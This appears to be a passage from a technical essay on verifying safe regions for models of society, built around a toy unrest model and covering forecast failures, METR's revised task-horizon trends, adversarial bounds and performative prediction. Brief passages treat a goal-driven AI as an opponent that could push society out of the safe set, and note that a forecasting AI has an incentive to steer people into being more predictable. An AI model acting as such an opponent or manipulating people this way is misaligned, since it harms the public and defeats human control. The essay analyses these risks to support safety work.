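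The first tournament's errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, although one would expect forecasts to get worse further ahead. Many series had jumped when the pandemic struck and later moved back towards their old levels, and the forecasters had relied too much on the latest figures. For the same final six months, the teams' autumn forecasts had about a fifth less error than their spring forecasts.

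The Collaborative concedes that its forecasters might do better in ordinary times. That wouldn't help much in designing a safe region, which has to hold in a pandemic too. But a poor forecast doesn't prove that no bound exists, since party support can vary unpredictably within a narrow range.

The evidence over longer spans is thinner but somewhat more encouraging. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, that particular borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly.

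The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The "base rate" columns show the score for always predicting the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
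|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists predicted nuclear status fairly well even 25 years ahead. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within that time and 9% to those that didn't. Border changes were harder to predict, and expertise didn't help. The error roughly doubled between 10 and 25 years, and experts gave an average probability of only 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years.

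Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this result, which they attribute to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Only three countries changed nuclear status, and the samples were tiny. Forecasting well also differs from bounding what can happen. Nine of the forty border questions ended in a change, and a robust guarantee that depended on borders would have had to allow for all nine, including the change to Russia's border with Ukraine.

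### A growth rate that its own measurers revised

A model of society could hardly leave out AI capability today, and estimates of how fast that capability grows have changed within a year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's task horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes half the time. (This is unrelated to the horizon of a safety check.) *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the task horizon of leading systems had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and added that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

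*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) repeated the exercise with more tasks. The doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, at 196 days, but it was 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (no interval given) for those released since 2024. Over two years, a doubling time of 207 days means growth of about 12 times, 131 days about 48 times, and 89 days about 300 times.

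Part of the revision came from a change in the tasks used for measurement. The old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and METR thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Two months later, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reported correcting a statistical mistake. The correction cut recent models' task horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, which would make recent growth somewhat slower. The note also reported that leaving out the few publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top performer, from about twelve hours to about seven. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, one of the original work's main authors had already warned that many people overstate its precision.

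The 2025 interval and the 2026 interval for models since 2023 do not overlap. Both can be correct because they cover different periods, but anyone who used the 2025 interval as a bound on future growth would have been wrong. That interval measured how uncertain the slope was if growth had followed one steady trend, and did not account for a change of trend.

The unrest model can fail in the same way. If the factor was 1.1 in the first half of the record and 1.2 in the second, a single fit that weights both halves equally gives a factor of about 1.15 and a safe region of |x| ≤ 1.33. The true region is now |x| ≤ 1, so a country at 1.3 would be classified as safe when it is not.

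### What stays fixed

Some parts of the world do follow lasting rules. Energy and mass are conserved whatever governments or markets do, and physical theory can support predictions well beyond past cases. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. This is a fair answer to the argument about past data, since engineers had reason to expect new bridges to follow the same mechanics as old ones.

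Populations also change slowly, because almost everyone who will be an adult in fifteen years is already alive. A review of long-range forecasts by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, quotes a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the prediction was about 4% too high. But *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the Tetlock study, quotes demographer Ronald Lee's advice that population projections need careful measures of their uncertainty, because governments use the projections to decide on taxes and pensions.

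An analyst should build physical and demographic constraints into the model, since they narrow the set of possible next states at little risk, but they don't narrow it enough. Conservation of mass guarantees that emitted carbon ends up somewhere, but the share that forests and soils absorb can change. The number of adults in 2040 is fairly predictable, barring a catastrophe or mass migration, but their willingness to obey a government is not. Conservation laws don't rule out a nuclear war. These constraints can support guarantees about food needs or the size of a workforce for a decade or two. A safe region for society as a whole also requires bounds on behaviour, which these constraints don't provide.

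### Signs that a model has gone stale

The clearest sign that the model is wrong is an outcome it rules out. If unrest differs from the predicted 1.1x + u by more than 0.1, then the factor, the bound on disturbances or the form of the rule is wrong, and the certificate is no longer justified.

This sign is least likely to appear when unrest is low. Suppose the factor has risen to 1.2 while the analyst still uses 1.1. Her prediction is too low by 0.1x before the disturbance is added. If disturbances are spread evenly over their range, the chance that one step reveals the change is x/2 for a positive x. When x is 1.5, the chance is 75%, but the country is already outside the new region. When x is 0.1, the chance is 5%, so a government that keeps unrest there would wait twenty steps on average for the first outcome that a factor of 1.1 rules out. During that time, it may believe that it can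 safely let unrest rise to 2.

Patterns among small errors can give an earlier warning. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten errors in a set of ten will have the same sign about once in 512 sets. The analyst can also fit the model separately to recent years and to the whole record. This comparison revealed the faster growth in AI task horizons. Even if the predictions still look good, she needs a new model if a variable she left out, such as trust, changes, or if conditions move outside those in the original data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, when the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified.

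Delgrange proposes that verification should continue while a system operates, and that the system should reject risky changes or collect more data whenever its safety margin falls below a threshold. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, but the unrest model shows how this rule could help. A country with unrest at 1.2 has a margin of 0.8 when the factor is 1.1. If a fit to recent years puts the factor at 1.15, the margin falls to 0.13. A government that had agreed to act once the margin fell below 0.3 would already be reducing unrest, whereas one that waited until the factor reached 1.2 would be outside the region by then.

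## Allowing for people and organisations that push against the boundary

The growth factor in the unrest example rose without anyone intending harm. Other influences come from people or organisations that want society to leave the safe set, or don't mind if it does, such as a hostile state, a criminal group or a firm that profits from weak rules. An AI system with its own aims would also belong in this group. The model still includes their actions in w, because the government doesn't choose them. But unlike noise, an opponent can observe the state of society and choose when to act.

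Suppose unrest stands at 2.5, with a growth factor of 1.1 and disturbances of at most 0.1. If the disturbances are uniformly random, a full push by the government almost always brings unrest back to 2, and the chance of ever leaving the safe set is below one in a thousand. If an opponent of the same strength instead pushes unrest upwards at every step, the country leaves the safe set at the nineteenth step.

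A record of small disturbances is also weaker evidence about what an opponent can do than about the range of random disturbances. Random disturbances spread evenly up to 0.2 would stay within 0.1 for twenty steps in a row only about once in a million trials, but an opponent capable of 0.2 can deliberately stay within 0.1 for that long.

An opponent can also read a published certificate. Robust invariance still holds in that case, because the definition already lets w take its worst value after the government has chosen u. But a certificate that depends on a secret, such as the timetable of inspections, no longer holds once the opponent has read it. Even a robust certificate lists its assumptions, so the opponent can see which bound to break.

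### How caution empties the region

When an opponent chooses w, robust invariance becomes a game in which some action must work against every opposing move. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, apply this game to an AI system and its user. They look for the largest set of situations from which some AI policy avoids failure for any user behaviour within a stated bound.

The unrest example shows how the answer depends on that bound. Let d be the opponent's strongest push. With d in place of 0.1, the earlier condition on the region's edge c becomes

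1.1c − 0.3 + d ≤ c, which gives c ≤ 3 − 10d.

As before, the edge is at 2 for d = 0.1 and at 1 for d = 0.2.

There is a second condition. Once the government has chosen u, the opponent can put the next state anywhere in a band of width 2d. The region must be at least that wide, so c must be at least d. Together the two conditions require

d ≤ 3 − 10d, which gives 11d ≤ 3 and so d ≤ 3/11, or about 0.273.

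When the opponent's pushes are bounded by exactly 3/11, the invariant safe region is |x| ≤ 0.273. If the bound is any higher, no such region exists, so an analyst who raises it from 0.27 to 0.28 as a precaution goes from a small region to none. At 0.28, under the worst pushes, even a country that starts with no unrest leaves the safe set at step 44. Raising the safe limit from 5 to 50 would only delay this to step 69.

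This kind of sudden loss also occurs outside the example. In *Topological bifurcations of minimal invariant sets for set-valued dynamical systems*, Lamb, Rasmussen and Rodrigues (2011) study the minimal invariant sets of systems with bounded noise, which are those that contain no smaller invariant set. They prove that when such a set changes qualitatively as conditions vary, it either jumps in size or suddenly disappears. At that point it also touches the set of states from which the system may fail to return.

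If the government always cancels as much of the deviation as it can, the smallest invariant set is |x| ≤ d, which grows with the opponent's strength, while the outer limit of 3 − 10d shrinks. They meet when d = 3/11, and both the smallest and the largest invariant regions are lost.

### Who moves first

So far the government has had to act before seeing the opponent's move. If it sees the move first, the requirement becomes

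for every x in R and every w in W there is a u in U such that f(x, u, w) is in R.

This condition uses the same words as the previous one in a different order, and it is easier to meet because the government can now respond to each push. The region therefore no longer has to be 2d wide. It extends to 3 − 10d, shrinking to the single point 0 when d reaches 0.3. Against an opponent of strength 0.28, a government that sees each push before acting can hold unrest within 0.2 indefinitely, whereas a government that must act first has no region in which it can do so.

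Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, developed the theory of such contests in continuous time, called differential games, in the 1950s. *Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games* (Hochart, 2019) shows that a player who can hold a region when the opponent has the advantage of responding can also hold it when the player has that advantage, but the reverse is not always true. The order makes no difference under what is now called Isaacs's condition, which is roughly that the fastest outward movement the opponent can force is the same whoever chooses first.

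Isaacs's condition holds whenever the two sides' influences add up, as they do in the unrest example. In continuous time, the region would therefore be the same whichever side chose first. In the version with steps, the government cannot change its choice until the next step. This delay causes the difference between 3/11 and 0.3, and faster decisions would reduce it.

Acting quickly helps less when the effect of one side's move depends on the other's. If a government has one patrol for two ports, it can always send the patrol to the port where it sees smugglers heading. But if the smugglers see the patrol first, they will always use the other port, however quickly each side acts.

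In viability theory, a set is a discriminating domain if the controller can keep the state inside it while seeing the opponent's current move, and a leadership domain if the controller can do so while committing first. Aubin's discriminating kernel is the largest discriminating domain within the safe set. But usage varies, and *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) defines the discriminating kernel as the states from which one control works for every disturbance. An assessor should therefore check what each side is assumed to know rather than rely on the name.

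### Justifying a bound on what others can do

A guarantee applies only under certain conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. Bajcsy and Fisac explain that for systems that stop aircraft colliding, these conditions include limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. For people, the limits can allow every available action or exclude some, such as knowingly harming oneself. Without good models of people, engineers have usually made very pessimistic assumptions about what people might do, and their machines have been overcautious as a result.

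Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using generative AI to predict what people might do in a given situation. This seems more promising for ordinary users than for opponents, because data on usual behaviour contains few examples of what a determined attacker would try, and an attacker who knows the model's predictions can do something they don't include. Bajcsy and Fisac's guarantee also covers only failures that the AI can recognise from its own information, which an opponent may be able to falsify.

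For states, firms, criminals and other AI systems, an assessor has four main grounds for a bound: physical limits, resources, law and deterrence.

Physical limits are the strongest because no opponent can change them. A missile cannot use more energy than its fuel contains. But a physical limit restricts only one route, and an opponent may find another. A power cable's capacity does not stop an attacker from bribing the grid's operators.

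Resources are easier to estimate than intentions, since budgets, troops and computing power leave traces. But an opponent can change its resources by borrowing, stealing or saving. Suppose a group can push by 0.1 per step on average. If it saves for ten steps and uses everything at once, it can push by 1. To keep unrest within 2 after that push, a government must have it at 1.18 or below just before, since 1.1 × 1.18 − 0.3 + 1 is about 2. The state should therefore include the opponent's reserve, because a bound on the average push is not enough.

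Law restrains those who obey it or expect to be caught. A firm can lobby to change a law, a criminal can break it, and a state can leave a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The nearest equivalent to law for an AI system is the set of rules its developer imposes, and those rules limit what the system can do only if something enforces them.

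Deterrence makes some actions unattractive to an opponent who expects retaliation and cares about it, but it doesn't limit what the opponent can do. An opponent can weaken deterrence by acting in secret, building defences or replacing a cautious leader with a reckless one. A worst-case guarantee that relies on deterrence therefore depends on assumptions about the opponent's motives, and the assessor should ask for those assumptions to be stated.

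Even a well-supported bound may be too low, so the assessor should also check how large an error the result can tolerate. With unrest at 1.5, the country is inside the region only while 3 − 10d is at least 1.5, so d can be at most 0.15. No margin remains if the opponent is 50% stronger than the assumed 0.1.

### Coalitions and growing opponents

Bounding each opponent's push separately can understate the danger, even if every bound is correct, because opponents may act together. Suppose three groups can each push by 0.1. The safe region is |x| ≤ 2 if only one pushes and |x| ≤ 1 if two coordinate. If all three do, their combined push of 0.3 exceeds 3/11 and no safe region exists. The bound has to cover the total push from everyone who might act together, including those who are enemies today. Counting potential opponents is especially hard for AI systems, because an operator with enough computing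 power can run many copies of one system, all with the same aims.

The opponent may also grow stronger. If its strength starts at 0.1 and rises by 5% per step, it passes the limit of 3/11 at the twenty-first step. If the government's strongest push is g, the calculation above gives d ≤ 10g/11, so the limit is about 91% of the government's strength. If the government grows by 3% per step while the opponent grows by 5%, the opponent passes the limit at the fifty-third step instead.

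The later date is no better than the earlier one for an endless guarantee. Each region has to lead into the next, as with a growth factor that keeps rising, so if there is no region at step 53, there is none now. The government can have an endless guarantee only if something permanently keeps the opponent's relative strength below the limit. Otherwise, it can only have a guarantee that expires.

### A lake whose users disagree

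Alvarez and colleagues apply the game form to a case where nobody is hostile but people disagree about the facts. They study Lake Bourget, the largest lake entirely within France. In 1974, about 300 tonnes of phosphorus flowed into it, enough to feed the algae that turn clear water murky. The inflow has since fallen a lot, and farming is now its main source.

The model has two state variables, the yearly phosphorus input L and the concentration P in the water:

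dL/dt = u

dP/dt = −bP + L + r·P^q/(m^q + P^q)

The action u is the speed at which farmers and local authorities change the input. The lake loses phosphorus at the rate b. The last term is the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. This release is at most r, and it is half of r when P equals m. The number q sets how steeply the release rises. The safe set requires an input of at least 25 tonnes a year, so that farming can continue, and a concentration of at most 24.76 micrograms per litre.

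The paper describes an imaginary committee of four. One member accepts the values fitted to the lake's records. Another thinks q could be anywhere from 2.2 to 2.3, and a third thinks the same of b. The fourth prefers a different formula, in which the sediment releases more phosphorus at low concentrations. The members don't have to agree, because the computer looks for a region in which, at every state, some action works for every combination of these beliefs.

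The states that every member considers recoverable do not always form an invariant safe region. Alvarez and colleagues show this with a mayor and a farmers' representative who have different models of a lake. In some states that both consider recoverable, the only option under the mayor's model is the fastest possible cut. If that model is right, the cut takes the lake to a state that is beyond rescue under the farmers' model, so the two no longer agree that the lake is recoverable.

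For the committee of four, the computer found a region with the limit at 24.76 and also with a stricter limit of 15. When m could also vary between 26 and 27, a range that includes its fitted value of 26.9, the computed region for the stricter limit was empty.

That looks like the sudden loss in the unrest example, but the published equations seem to contradict it. At a concentration of 10 and the minimum input, under the least favourable values in the stated ranges, the lake loses 22.0 units a year, receives 6.9 and gets at most 14.5 back from the sediment. The concentration therefore falls, and holding the input at its minimum should keep it below 10 for ever. The empty result may come from the approximation, which divides states and actions into a grid.

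The method also has to cover whole ranges of the disputed values. If one member believed that b was 2.1 and r was 100, and another believed that b was 2.2 and r was 80, the method would allow for every combination within those ranges. The researchers acknowledge that this can make the region smaller than necessary. The study also does not test resistance to an opponent, because the input changes exactly as the committee decides. The first equation has no disturbance term to represent, for example, a farmer secretly using more fertiliser.

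### If others are self-interested rather than hostile

Treating a merely self-interested party as hostile is safe, but it makes the computed region smaller than necessary. *A Modified Riccati Transformation* proves a version of this for systems made of linked parts, where treating one part as a worst-case disturbance gives a region inside the true viability kernel. Assuming instead that others pursue their own goals can recover some of the lost region.

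*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) gives the example of two programs that share files. Each wants to keep downloading, which it can do only when the other uploads. Neither can guarantee any downloads if its partner is hostile. But if one announces that it will upload first and then copy its partner's last move, the partner can keep downloading only by continuing to upload, so a partner that wants files will cooperate. Assuming that the partner pursues its own goals changes the condition in the game form from "for every opposing move" to "for every move that serves the other side's goals".

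The same assumption can double the region in the unrest example. Suppose a domestic group can push by 0.2, which limits a cautious government to |x| ≤ 1. Suppose also that the group profits from some unrest but would lose its own property in a serious crisis, so it never adds to unrest once the level reaches 1.5. Only the ordinary disturbance of 0.1 then remains. Below 1.5, the worst next state is 1.65 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.55. Above 1.5, the earlier calculation applies, so the region is again |x| ≤ 2.

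There is a case for relying on people's goals, which *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) argues are often easier to identify than a detailed model of their behaviour. But *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) considers this reliance reasonable only when the others are rational and their objectives are known. Car racing meets these conditions unusually well, since everyone knows what the drivers want. Even there, *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) guarantees the following car a safe path only if the leading car takes its own best safe path.

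Many of these methods look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing its strategy alone. As Fisman and colleagues note, its stability depends on each party believing that the others will keep to their strategies. It also doesn't protect against several parties changing strategy together. *Careful Autonomous Agents in Environments With Multiple Common Resources* (2022) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether self-interested agents have an equilibrium that meets a given objective and never exhausts their shared resources. An algorithm can decide this when resource levels are bounded, but the computing time can grow doubly exponentially.

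If the theory about the domestic group is wrong, perhaps because a foreign government has promised to cover the group's losses, a country with unrest at 1.5 leaves the safe set at the twenty-second step. A push stronger than 0.1 while unrest is above 1.5 would refute the theory, and the government can watch for one. But by then unrest is already outside |x| ≤ 1, the only region the government can hold against a hostile group.

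## Accounting for the AI's own effect on the model

People can invalidate a safe region without being hostile or self-interested, because they adjust, often without noticing, to whatever an AI does. An analyst computes the region from a model of how people behave, but when an AI or a government acts on the result, people respond to those actions and their behaviour no longer matches the model.

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) formalizes this circularity. In ordinary planning under uncertainty, the probabilities are fixed, and the planner may choose any decision that satisfies a constraint with high enough probability. When people respond to the decision, their response changes the probabilities that determine whether the decision is allowed.

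### A side effect in the unrest example

Suppose that measures against unrest cause resentment, so that unrest feeds on itself faster whenever the government intervenes. An intervention of size |u| adds 0.1|u| to the growth factor:

x' = (1.1 + 0.1|u|)x + u + w.

The bounds are still 0.3 for the government and 0.1 for the disturbance. At the edge c of a region, a full push raises the factor to 1.13, and invariance requires

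1.13c − 0.3 + 0.1 ≤ c, which gives 0.13c ≤ 0.2 and so c ≤ 1.54.

A gentler push wouldn't help, because at this level of unrest each unit of push adds back only about 15% of what it removes. The region therefore shrinks from |x| ≤ 2 to about |x| ≤ 1.54. If the side effect were ten times as strong, the region would shrink to |x| ≤ 0.5, and an intervention would add more than it removed whenever unrest was above 1.

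An analyst who fitted her model to years with little intervention would have found a factor close to 1.1 and a limit of 2. Suppose unrest is at 1.5, and the government relies on that limit and relaxes its measures until unrest reaches 1.7. Under the worst disturbance, a full push can no longer bring unrest back down. It passes 2 at the ninth step and leaves the safe set at the twenty-sixth. The government could have held unrest at 1.5 indefinitely, and might have done so without the certificate.

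### An old problem in economics

Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, describes the answer that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph crosses the unit square from left to right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where R(p) = p. A forecast at that point comes true after it is published.

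This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but such a forecast can describe a disaster. For example, either "nobody will withdraw their savings" or "everybody will withdraw their savings" may come true if a trusted source publishes it.

In 1976, Robert Lucas made a similar argument about the models that governments used to choose policies. He argued that the relationships economists had fitted to past data depended on what people expected governments to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the relationships economists used to predict its effects. In the usual example, older data suggested that a country could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But people who came to expect the inflation built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. The analyst's factor of 1.1 is a relationship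 of this kind.

Many economists responded by building models on things they thought policy would not change, such as people's preferences. That approach looks weaker for AI because recommendations also shape preferences, as Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) observe in *Performative Prediction*.

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. When a safe region is used for control, the measurements of the state can become unreliable, as well as the model of its dynamics. If ministers lose their jobs when the unrest figure passes 2, officials have a reason to classify riots as something else. Once they record only 80% of unrest, a reading of 1.6 means that actual unrest is already at 2.

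### How performative prediction works

Perdomo and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the probabilities of the data that will arise once that model is in use. Its sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the model can affect the world:

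distance between D(θ) and D(θ') ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ'.

The distance on the left is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if probability were soil. When ε = 0, predictions have no effect on the world.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces itself. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would produce. The difference shows up in an example from the paper, a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Take a coin that leans towards heads, with

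chance of heads = 0.7 + 0.2θ, and forecast = 0.5 + θ.

Half the coins lean towards tails in the same way. The stable setting is θ = 0.25, where the forecast is 75% and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal setting, which minimizes the average squared error, is θ = 1/3, where the forecast is 83% but the true chance is only 77%. Deliberately overstating the chance of heads makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts of society would have the same incentive to make people more predictable.

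They also compare stable points to echo chambers. We can check whether a model is stable by refitting it on current data and seeing whether anything improves. But the same data generally can't show whether the model is optimal, because they don't record what people would do under a different model.

The usual way to reach a stable point is to retrain repeatedly, fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this works if

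ε < γ/β.

Here γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (the function that scores the model's errors), and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change. Each round multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, all starting models converge to a single stable model. In the coin example, a forecaster who starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, removing 80% of the remaining error each time.

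If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, much like a traffic forecast that every driver acts on. Each retrained model predicts the opposite of the last, forever, and no stable model exists.

### Convergence says little about the path

Suppose the analyst refits the unrest model after every step, and each refit removes half of the remaining error in the growth factor. Her estimate rises from 1.1 to 1.115, then to 1.1225, and reaches 1.129 at the fifth refit. Unrest still starts at 1.7, and the country faces the worst disturbance. Her limit is 2 at the start. After one step it falls to 1.74, and unrest is 1.72, still within the limit. After the second step the limit is 1.63 and unrest is 1.74, so the model gives its first warning, but by then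 even full effort can't guarantee a return. Her predictions are almost perfect for the last twenty steps before the country leaves the safe set.

The convergence theorem permits this because it concerns the distance between models and involves no safe set. The loss it uses is an average, which a single disastrous year may barely affect. The basic framework also has no memory, so the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever anyone deployed before it. An early mistake therefore leaves no trace once retraining has converged, whereas a society may be unable to recover from one.

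### Extensions to control and reinforcement learning

Later work adds the missing memory. In the stateful version, which *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses, the population's next condition depends on both the current model and the population's current condition. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) goes further and lets the controller's policy change the dynamics themselves, much as interventions raised the growth factor above. Each step t has its own sensitivity, ε_t, to the choice of policy. The paper shows that a unique stable policy exists if a weighted sum of these sensitivities is small enough. Early steps get the most weight because their effects have the longest time to spread.

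In a system that corrects its own deviations, Cai and colleagues' condition is met if the plain sum of the sensitivities is small. In an unstable system, the sensitivity it allows at the first step shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. With growth of 10% per step and the other constants unchanged, extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 makes the requirement more than 800 times stricter. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it might still have a stable policy. But Cai and colleagues also simulated an investor trading ten stocks over 60 days, using the same sensitivities in different orders. When the system was unstable, training settled if the small sensitivities came first, and diverged if the large ones came first or the order was random.

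That is a problem for deploying an AI in an unstable society, where people's first reactions may be the strongest and the hardest to predict.

If people respond too strongly or abruptly to a model, a single stable model may not exist, or may be extremely hard to compute. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by letting an institution choose at random among several models, so that the mixture is stable on average even if none of the individual models is. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds such mixtures with exponentially fewer deployments. This reduction would matter for society because every deployment is an experiment on the people affected.

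Mixtures achieve less in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy for acting over many steps. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. Local stability weighs possible improvements by how often the deployed policies visit each situation, and a mixture can always achieve it, however erratically the environment responds. Global stability weighs them by how often the alternative policy would visit each situation. Mandal constructs a chain of states that leads to either a permanently good or a permanently bad end. In this chain, a mixture is exactly locally stable, but every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount. This is a serious gap for safety because the deployed policy may almost never visit the situations that matter most.

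Limiting how much a policy can change the probabilities of moving between states reduces the shortfall but doesn't eliminate it. When the learner observes only the paths that its own policies produce, the unavoidable shortfall is at least proportional to that limit times g/(1 − g), where g is the weight on each further step into the future. This multiplier is 9 for g = 0.9 and 99 for g = 0.99, so people's responses can increase the shortfall more when later outcomes carry more weight. Mandal also assumes that the environment reacts to whichever policy the institution has drawn, but a public that knew about the lottery could react to the lottery itself.

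These results concern expected costs or rewards, and none provides an invariant region. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work in the field had accepted stable policies that are not the best available. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models how a population responds over time but aims for good performance once the population has settled, whereas a safe region has to hold throughout the transition.

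### Putting people's response into the state

The circularity disappears if the model includes the response to the AI's actions. Bajcsy and Fisac do this for an AI and its user by combining the condition of the world, the AI's internal state and the user's beliefs and intentions into one state. Each part changes by its own rule, and the AI's actions affect all three. The usual definition of robust invariance then applies to the enlarged system.

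In the unrest example, let h be resentment, measured by how much it adds to the growth factor. Suppose it halves at each step unless new interventions renew it:

x' = (1.1 + h)x + u + w

h' = 0.5h + 0.05|u|.

If the government keeps intervening at full strength, h settles at 0.03 and the limit is again 1.54. But a country with no history of intervention starts with h = 0, and its limit is 1.61. The size of the safe region now depends on the government's past interventions. For example, a country at 1.58 is safe if it has no such history, but not if its people have lived under constant intervention.

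How quickly resentment fades matters even more. If it never fades, so that h' = h + 0.1|u|, there is no invariant region. The worst disturbance forces the government to push by at least 0.1 per step on average in the long run. This raises the growth factor by an average of at least 0.01 per step, so it eventually passes 3, beyond which no region is invariant.

This repair has two drawbacks. First, it enlarges the state. One variable for resentment is manageable, but a real model might need separate variables for trust in the AI, skill in getting around it, and the habits of each group that responds differently. Second, the AI may be unable to observe these variables. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a person's internal state and way of making decisions are generally unknown to the AI.

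The second problem is that data on people's responses exist only after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who grow more aggressive around self-driving cars. More testing beforehand would not have revealed this change, because nobody was used to the cars yet. Their advice to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations is sensible, but it doesn't give the verifier a bound on how people will respond.

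### What staged deployment can reveal

Deploying an AI in stages is the obvious way to get such data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, show how to do so while limiting the risk at every stage. Their simulated bank begins by sending every loan application to a human reviewer. It then lets a model approve more applications automatically, in steps, each of which must satisfy

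observed loss + margin for sampling error + τ × size of the step ≤ limit.

The method evaluates the loss at the new threshold, using data from the previous stage. The last margin covers applicants' response to the change. If τ is at least as large as their sensitivity, the method guarantees with 90% confidence that the risk stays below the limit at every stage. In the simulation, applicants reduced their apparent risk by up to 0.3 whenever that was enough to win approval. Larger values of τ led to more steps, each of them smaller.

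Unlike plain retraining, this gives protection along the way, but it needs a starting point with no risk and a limit on how sensitive people are, set before anyone has seen them respond. Li and colleagues suggest estimating that limit from knowledge of the field. A bank can start with no risk by reviewing every application by hand, but a society has no setting at which the risk is zero. They also assume that applicants respond immediately and have no memory of earlier stages.

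Small stages may not produce enough evidence either. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, considers a controller that doesn't know whether its device is healthy or worn. Running the device harder earns more and reveals more about its condition, but would also use up a worn device's limited tolerance for heat. However long the controller waits, there is a fixed limit on how much evidence it can gather without exceeding what a worn device could stand. It needs enough evidence before it takes the first action that would leave a worn device with no safe way to continue, because the observation from that action comes too late to justify it.

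The analyst faces much the same difficulty. She can detect the side effect by watching for outcomes that a factor of 1.1 rules out. If disturbances are spread evenly over their range, a full push at unrest of 0.1 reveals the side effect only 1.5% of the time, so she would need about 67 tests on average. At unrest of 1.5 she would need only four or five, but that is almost at the edge of the true region. Tests at low unrest are better at ruling out strong effects. A side effect ten times as large would show up in 15% of them, so twenty clean results would be fairly good evidence against it.

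Saligrama also proves that safe learning succeeds when a controller can repeat an informative experiment and return to the same safe starting point each time. Hard braking is one example, because it is safe and reveals how well the brakes work. Some uses of AI in society may nearly meet this condition, such as a change to a benefits form that an office can reverse within a week. But Saligrama assumes that the unknown system stays the same during the tests, whereas people remember earlier trials and may behave differently in the next one.

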